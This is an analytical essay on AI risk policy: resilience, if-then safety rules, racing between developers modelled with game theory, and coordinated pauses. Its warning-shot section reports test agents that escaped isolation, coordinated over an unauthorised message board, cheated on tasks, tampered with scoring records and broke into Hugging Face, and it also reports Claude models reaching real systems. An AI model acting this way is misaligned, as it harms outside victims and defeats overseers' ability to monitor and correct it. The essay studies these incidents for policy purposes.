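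Unreliable probabilities weaken arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. If nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is negligible, or be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that restrictions would make things worse. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a principle about legitimate government rather than a finding about AI. It is reasonable for burdensome or coercive rules, but it gives little reason to reject rules that impose little burden. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers can also ask experts for something other than a probability. They might ask, for example, what evidence would change an expert's mind.

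### Preparing for harm of any kind

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to restricting AI is resilience, a society's ability to absorb, limit and recover from harm, whichever technology caused it. Their many recommendations include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems. They call most of these policies "no regret" because they would help however AI turns out.

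Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the internet. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded by improving defences rather than restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, repaired their software faster and used automatic tools to find weaknesses. Attackers had the same tools, but defenders had better access to the systems they were protecting. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These checks could stop an attacker whether they had learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

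They contrast this with "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. This barrier fails all at once if someone steals a model or discovers a cheap way to train one. They also estimate that openly available models lag the frontier by a few months at most, so restrictions delay access by only that long. This is a strong point, but as with any other delay, a few months are worth having if hospitals and power companies use them to repair their systems.

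Resilience can interrupt a catastrophe before it is complete, as when a laboratory refuses an order for dangerous DNA, but it cannot help humanity recover from extinction. It is least convincing as a defence against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They also admit that governments have been poor at resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

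Their position has since moved closer to that of the people they criticise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence, but they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, and plan regular tests for early warning of it. The first results were reassuring, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

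Adoption is slow, but a model can do harm before anyone adopts it. It can act inside the company that is training it, where most of the usual obstacles to new technology are missing. In that case, early warning depends on what the company notices.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

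Early rules can become outdated within a year. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. By autumn 2024, OpenAI was getting large improvements by letting a model compute for longer when answering questions, and the threshold did not count that computing.

The dilemma is less severe for rules designed to produce evidence. If companies must report accidents and let outsiders examine their models, officials learn something even when they have misjudged the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such rules, and so do many people who fear extinction. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report has important limitations and that serious incidents could go unreported.

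### A warning shot in July 2026

A warning shot is a survivable incident that reveals a danger capable of far greater harm. Waiting is a much better policy if a warning shot comes before any catastrophe and people respond to the warning. OpenAI used the term for one of its own incidents in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It intended the AI agents doing the tests to work separately and without internet access, but they got around those restrictions, communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data there and also gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had built for internal research and never released.

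Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scoring system accept the results, and some tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, its scoring system did not make the check that worried them, so the break-in gained them nothing.

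The agents pursued a trivial goal by harmful means, like Bostrom's problem-solving machine, though on a far smaller scale. Nothing in these findings suggests that they sought power over people.

OpenAI then locked away the model, paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning in many tests and training runs. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a good time to slow down", The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

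On an optimistic reading, this is how learning from failure should work. Nobody died, outsiders investigated, and the company accepted costs and delays. Effective precautions were also available. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. In later trials of the same kind, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when it ran with the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's public products.

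A more worrying interpretation is that OpenAI was lucky the agents were easy to find. Their attempts to alter records were aimed at a scoring program. A more capable system might use similar methods to deceive the people supervising it, who could see the first sign only after they were no longer able to stop it. The researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

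The dates support the second reading. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Security staff dealt with a related failure in early July without understanding its cause, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI discovered it through its own alarm. By then, OpenAI had had evidence of the problem for nearly eight weeks.

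Anthropic found similar incidents when it searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests. In July it announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which staff discovered only in August because the first search had missed some records. In all four cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The errors were partly human, and the models' behaviour may be less alarming than in OpenAI's case, but the January incident still went unnoticed for six months.

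People may notice a warning and still not act on it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report documenting 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the Hugging Face hack was new and asks why this one attracted so much attention. The reaction in Washington was mixed. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the risks of superintelligence, said people there were "already freaking out quite a bit". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in the city a week later to press for the speedy release of OpenAI's latest model.

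The incident is better evidence that a company will respond to a public failure than that it will notice a hidden one. It weakens the claim that warnings never come in time to be useful. But it gives little reason to rely on the next warning, because the time available to respond depends on how far the models improve before people recognise the warning.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

If-then rules are a middle position between imposing strong rules now and waiting for harm. Developers or legislators decide in advance which evidence would show that a model is dangerous and what must happen when that evidence appears. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the idea, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer has such a model, then it must ensure that users cannot easily get that help from it. Other rules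 might require tighter security or a pause.

A rule that takes effect only when a dangerous capability appears imposes little burden if the capability never arrives. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can support the same rule, because sceptics expect it never to take effect. Officials also do not need to draft an emergency law in the weeks after a scare. But the rule works only if somebody detects the capability in time and the developer then does what it promised.

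OpenAI's safety policy had an if-then rule of this kind. The company promised to halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, Platformer noted in *A big week for AI denialism* that the model's behaviour seemed to match part of the policy's definition of "critical", and asked OpenAI whether the model qualified. OpenAI did not reply. In August the company announced that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the policy (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

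A company may have good reasons to revise a rule it wrote before it had seen such a model, and OpenAI did pause some of its training. But a commitment is weak if the company that made it can reword it when the trigger approaches. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds, including the one for AI that automates AI research, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

Measurement is the harder problem. An if-then rule lets development continue as long as the model lacks a dangerous capability, so evaluators need a test that a model without that capability would fail. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on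 information from Anthropic to reach this conclusion.

Capability tests also don't show what a model will do when nobody is checking. In its August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR assessed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

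This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything. The finding still counts against waiting for a trigger. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, that protection will disappear as they improve, leaving people dependent on the detection methods that METR doubts. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It lists as limitations of its analysis that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

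METR had far more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but reached no clearer answer. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that, contrary to Anthropic's judgement, they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several reasonable interpretations. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the models had crossed the threshold.

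Developers can allow for poor measurement by acting when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers can also set the trigger well below the dangerous level, with enough margin to cover any capability the models might gain between tests and while people respond. Both approaches cause false alarms. The worse the tests are, the more an if-then rule resembles an ordinary precaution that applies from the start.

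Governments would also need the capacity to act once a trigger was met. *Radical Optionality* argues for building that capacity now. It assumes that AI could bring a change as great as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form that change will take. A law that orders a pause is of little use if no agency has the staff to examine a model or the legal power to stop its developer. These preparations restrict very little in the meantime, so many people who would otherwise wait could accept them.

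### Sudden and accumulating risk

Everything so far has assumed that the catastrophe would have a fairly definite beginning. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes "decisive" risk, which comes from an abrupt event such as a superintelligent system escaping human control, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms interact and gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

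In her main example of the second kind, AI contributes to manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and the loss of rights. None of these would destroy civilisation alone, but together they leave people distrustful and institutions fragile. A large cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived then sets off conflict and permanent collapse. This is harder to picture than a rogue machine, and it is not obvious that the collapse would be permanent. But the individual harms are familiar, and some have already begun.

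A sudden risk may cause no visible damage until it is too late, so rules have to exist beforehand and any triggers have to be set well below the dangerous level. Reactive governance has a much better chance against an accumulating risk, which causes plenty of damage to learn from along the way. Courts and legislators can deal with fraud, surveillance or lost jobs as they appear.

Warning signs can fail because each harm may seem tolerable and no single event shows that the total has become dangerous. Anyone waiting for a dramatic warning could wait through the whole decline. Testing one model at a time would not reveal this decline either. Governments would need to track wider conditions, such as how far people trust elections or how many essential services depend on the same AI system. Resilience matters most here, though the harms that Kasirzadeh describes would also erode it.

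Many remedies for accumulating harm concern how people use AI, and a single country can adopt many of these without waiting for others. Limits on developing frontier models address sudden risk more directly, and they are the measures a developer would lose most by adopting alone.

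## Why would a careful developer not simply slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone bears the full cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that reaching a new capability a month sooner would earn a company $2 billion and raise the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If the company would lose $1 trillion in the catastrophe, the extra risk has an expected cost to it of $1 billion, so the company still gains by hurrying. If the world as a whole would lose $100 trillion, the expected cost to everyone is $100 billion. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

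These numbers are invented, but they show that even a monopolist would go too fast. Competition gives a developer another reason to hurry, because some of the $2 billion would otherwise go to a rival. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of competition from that of the externality. Three simulated companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on the computing power they devote to research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. On average, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in risk and the externality accounts for the rest. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, the contest accounts for 44%.

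The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the simulated companies race at that speed, so the model is not evidence that real companies are racing. But the model's shared limit is the one that best serves the three companies' own interests, ignoring everyone else's. Companies could therefore all prefer a much slower pace and still not choose it.

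### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a contest affects precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

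A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, it does not care which team succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the next, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses precautions of 0.5, which give a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, the runner-up can win by cutting its own to just under 0.3. Winning this way gives the runner-up almost a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so it prefers to compete. The leader has to reduce its precautions to 0.4 before the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting. The leader then wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's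 precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1, which means that the greatest possible advantage in capability is worth as much as abandoning all precautions:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own capability | Every team knows every capability |
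|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams increases the danger because losing is worse. More teams usually increase it too, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Adding teams does not increase the danger if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The danger falls in every case as skill becomes more important. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, doubling *µ*, the importance of skill, reduces the risk from 67% to 42%.

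Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that does not know how it compares with its rivals cannot tell whether cutting a precaution would win the race or only add risk. If it learns that a rival is close behind, or that its own capability is low, it has more reason to take that risk.

This complicates the case for openness between developers, but I would not conclude that they should keep everything secret. Developers in 2026 test their own models constantly, so the column in which nobody knows anything hardly applies to them. Their practical choice is between the other two columns, where sharing is harmless at high enmity and helpful at low enmity. But if *µ* is 2, sharing makes a two-team race more dangerous at both levels of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust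 an agreement needs.

The result concerns information about who is ahead. A developer can publish a better safety technique, or a report on an accident, without revealing much about its position relative to rivals. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company is following its safety rules without telling rivals how capable its models are.

In Li Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their research on making AI more capable slow down to the pace they would choose together, because none of them can get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier result because Armstrong's teams learn who is ahead without losing their leads. But real companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

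### Two games with different remedies

A simpler way to analyse the problem is to imagine two companies that each either restrain themselves or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The numbers are only there to rank the outcomes and make the arithmetic easy. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
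|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining itself. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

The second table is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt:

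| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a company's best outcome is joint restraint, but it does not want to hold back alone. Perhaps it takes the danger seriously enough that winning the race would not make up for the extra risk. If company A thinks company B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 50%. Two companies with these payoffs can still race because each expects the other to.

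Assurance solves the second problem. If an inspector could convince each company that the other was holding back, both would hold back without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still race after seeing the same proof, because racing would get it 4 instead of 3. The companies would need a penalty for racing worth more than 1, or an equally large reward for restraint.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can also help. Suppose each company restrains itself until the other races, and then races in every round after that. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so keeping the truce is the better choice if the chance of each further round is more than 50%. Inspection helps because a company cannot retaliate against cheating it does not notice. But if one company could gain a decisive lead before the others reacted, only one round might matter.

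Assurance is harder with more companies. Suppose one company racing is enough to undo the benefit of the others' restraint, and each rival is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others. A company with three rivals can be 51% confident that all three will hold back, which is just above the threshold. With a fourth rival, its confidence falls to 41%, and racing becomes the better choice.

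### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, identifies five factors that could make companies more willing to hold back together. The table applies them to the assurance game.

| Factor | Change in the assurance game | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose enough for rivals to see that they keep their word |
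| Shared upside | Joint restraint pays 5 each instead of 4 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | The lone restrainer gets 1.5 instead of 1 | Customers stay with a safer company that has fallen behind |
| Low advantage | The lone racer gets 2 instead of 3 | A regulator fines the company that neglected safety |
| Shared downside | Joint racing pays 1.5 each instead of 2 | Courts make careless companies pay for the harm they do |

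Each of the last four changes, by itself, lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%. Changes like these can also turn one game into the other. If the lone racer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma were 2.5 instead of 4, restraint would be the better choice whenever the other company was more than two-thirds likely to show restraint.

Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, yet they do not all cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have already made carelessness expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. AI companies could cooperate on safety and still compete in other ways, as drug companies do.

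### Which game are developers playing?

Public statements by AI companies suggest an assurance game. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another that September.

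A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say the same things. It prefers joint restraint to a joint race, and it wants its rivals to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation this way. Anthropic's essay gives some support for that description, warning of an "enormous" incentive to defect quietly, because a company that continued while others paused could take the lead.

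The companies' written safety policies are better evidence because they describe what a company will do if its rivals are less careful. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

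Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

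These are roughly the choices a company would make in an assurance game, though with a threshold much higher than 50%. One careless competitor with a similar model is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. The policy says the company would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit it to doing so.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI planned to rewrite the framework but was still using it on September 1.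 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity.

In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The newer clauses instead protect a company from being the only one to hold back. But if several developers adopt them, each could use another's lapse to justify its own, much like the successive cuts in precautions that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

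In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This looks more like conditional cooperation than a fixed preference for racing. It is only weak evidence about what AI companies would do, though, because they have much more at stake than people in a simple experiment.

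### Would a lone pause achieve anything?

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would change who leads the field but would not create the wider deliberation that a slowdown is supposed to allow. It adds in its safety policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

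Any company that thinks it is the most careful can use this argument. The legal scholar Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each developer might believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and it is convenient for a company to believe that it is careful. The argument is also weaker against a short delay, since a company may be able to delay briefly without losing its lead.

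In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published a letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none of them could be confident the others would follow. Some companies may also have thought the danger did not justify a pause, and we cannot tell from the outcome which explanation is right.

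Companies have occasionally held back alone. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's delay did not stop the rush to sell chatbots, and it let a competitor shape the market. But Anthropic is now one of the leading developers, so the delay did not ruin the company.

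OpenAI's pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face attack is a more recent example. The monitoring it introduced adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to The Next Web. Berkowitz reports that Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without a promise from anyone else. However, it was responding to a failure of its own models that had embarrassed the company and exposed its computers, and a business has plenty of selfish reasons to fix a problem like that. A harder test would be to give up as much before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a harm that would fall mostly on other people.

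A lone slowdown may also do some good even if nobody fully matches it. In Li Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would suit all three, the other two slow down part of the way toward it. This reduces risk, though much less than a common rule would.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety as well as erode it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure then encourages others to adopt it. He does not use the phrase to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

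He gives recruitment as an example. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

In the payoff tables, the recruits, customers and reputation that a careful company might gain count as a reward for restraint. If that reward were worth more than 1, restraint would be its better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever its rivals did.

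Safety frameworks may be the best example of a practice that spread. GovAI, a research organisation, says these voluntary policies provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the frameworks now contain clauses that make some precautions depend on what rivals do. A company can publish a safety policy, or let an evaluator work in its offices, without losing much time. A long delay would set it back far more, and the engineers and customers who admire its caution might still prefer the best model.

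Amodei also recognises that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead, and he thinks its record vindicates the strategy. Yet he now wants legislation to govern the pace of development, which suggests that he does not expect good examples to be enough.

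### Could the companies just do it?

After the four companies endorsed a slower pace in September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their proposal was a stunt before the midterm elections or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that serve the industry.

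The test is less revealing than Sacks suggests. A company that sincerely prefers joint restraint will still race in either game if it expects its rivals to race, so its refusal to slow down alone does not show that it is insincere. But any company can claim to prefer joint restraint, so Sacks is right to ask for more than words. A sincere company can take smaller steps that a cynical one would avoid, such as spending a fifth more on computing to monitor its models or giving outsiders access that it cannot easily withdraw. These steps would also help rivals trust its promises about larger ones.

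*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI development. It argues that people overestimate the gains from racing and underestimate the dangers, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race as well. If that is correct, a developer may be better off holding back.

The advantage of being first is open to doubt. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the law to become clearer. These benefits often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no end point, in which case losing the lead for a few months matters less. Askell and colleagues describe their own analysis as a pessimistic scenario, which assumes that the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

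Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, the belief that everyone is racing is self-fulfilling. If each company thinks its rivals are less than 50% likely to hold back, they all race, and each then has evidence that it was right. Journalists and researchers who describe a race as inevitable may therefore help to cause one. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting such misconceptions, working together on shared research problems and allowing more outside oversight.

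Better beliefs would not be enough if even one important developer faced a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does. Knowing this, A races too and gets 2 instead of 1. A cannot change B's choice by proving its own good intentions. B will hold back only if racing becomes less rewarding or restraint becomes more rewarding.

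## What could developers agree on, and how would anyone check it?

Some developers would hold back if they could see their rivals doing so, and others would need a penalty or a reward as well. Possible agreements range from sharing accident reports to pausing development. The agreements that would slow a race most are also the hardest to check.

### From shared reports to a pause

Under the least demanding agreement, developers would tell one another about accidents and share safety research. If one company's agents escape from a test, the others can look for the same flaw in their own systems. American pilots have had a similar arrangement since 1976. They send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. Sharing reduces the time and money that precautions take, so a careful company falls less far behind its competitors. But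 it does little to reduce the reward for hurrying, and a company may not report an accident that would reveal what its newest model can do. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pushed for measures that keep options open or show people what is coming, such as transparency laws, and that these were not enough.

Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A rival's engineers know where to look for faults and have a strong incentive to find them, but also to exaggerate them and to study the model's strengths. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, cites a survey of 51 experts in which scrutiny between companies was one of the least popular proposals, though more respondents agreed with it than disagreed. Even a thorough test covers only the model the developer hands over, so it gives rivals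 no assurance about what else the company is training.

With common risk thresholds, developers would all adopt the same if-then rules. They would then share a definition of a lapse, which would make it harder for companies to loosen their rules one after another, each citing someone else's lapse. But a common threshold would achieve little if every company assessed its own models against it.

Developers could agree to a shared evaluator, an outside organisation that examines all of them by the same methods. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and shows the results to the heads of the other companies. An AI evaluator could similarly reassure developers about one another. That might be enough if each developer prefers to be careful as long as the others are (an assurance game), but not if each does better by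 cutting corners whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

Limits on the pace of development reduce the reward for hurrying, since a company that finishes early has to wait. Developers could cap the computing power they use for research, as in Gan's simulation, or set a minimum time between one model and the next. They would have to choose a measure of pace, and their engineers would then look for ways to advance that it did not count.

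The most far-reaching option is a pause, in which companies stop a defined part of development until stated conditions are met. A pause gives researchers the most time and costs the companies the most revenue. It also creates the strongest temptation to cheat, because a company that carried on while the others paused would gain on all of them.

### One model's path through a coordinated pause

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop for six months regardless of their test results. Alaga and Schuett instead propose that developers continue until any developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, at which point all of them stop related work until they have understood and dealt with the problem.

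Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, have hired the same auditor, and A is halfway through training a model called Heron. The auditor gives Heron 50 problems of the kind that come up in virus labs, such as working out why a culture died. The companies have agreed that a model fails if it solves 30 or more, and Heron solves 34.

Company A stops training Heron and postpones any similar models. It restricts access to an earlier, similar model that customers already use, and it withholds a paper describing the training method. A could not have restricted access to the earlier model if it had published the model's parameters, which is why Alaga and Schuett say members should not release frontier models openly.

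The auditor then notifies the other three. B is training a model of about the same size on mostly the same data, so it stops too. D already sells a comparable model and limits who can use it. C says its model is smaller and works differently, and that it should be free to continue. Alaga and Schuett suggest judging similarity by factors such as architecture, size, training data and computing power. They leave the exact definition, which could be worth billions of dollars to C, to later research.

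During the pause, A cuts Heron off from the internet and guards it against theft. A's researchers and the auditor trace the ability mainly to a collection of laboratory manuals in the training data. They remove much of that knowledge with further training, add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and plan to give full access only to biologists whose identity A has checked.

The auditor tests Heron again with new questions, and specialists try to bypass the filter. The companies have set a stricter standard for resuming than for stopping, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, so to pass, Heron must solve no more than 15 of the 50. It solves 11. On day 75 the auditor lets A resume, and B resumes when its own model passes.

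The scheme gives developers much less reason to hide a failed test. A can accept a failure more easily if B has to stop as well, and B has a reason to help A avoid failures, since they stop B's work too. Researchers can also study a dangerous model under secure conditions before anyone releases it, which Alaga and Schuett describe as turning would-be catastrophes into warning shots.

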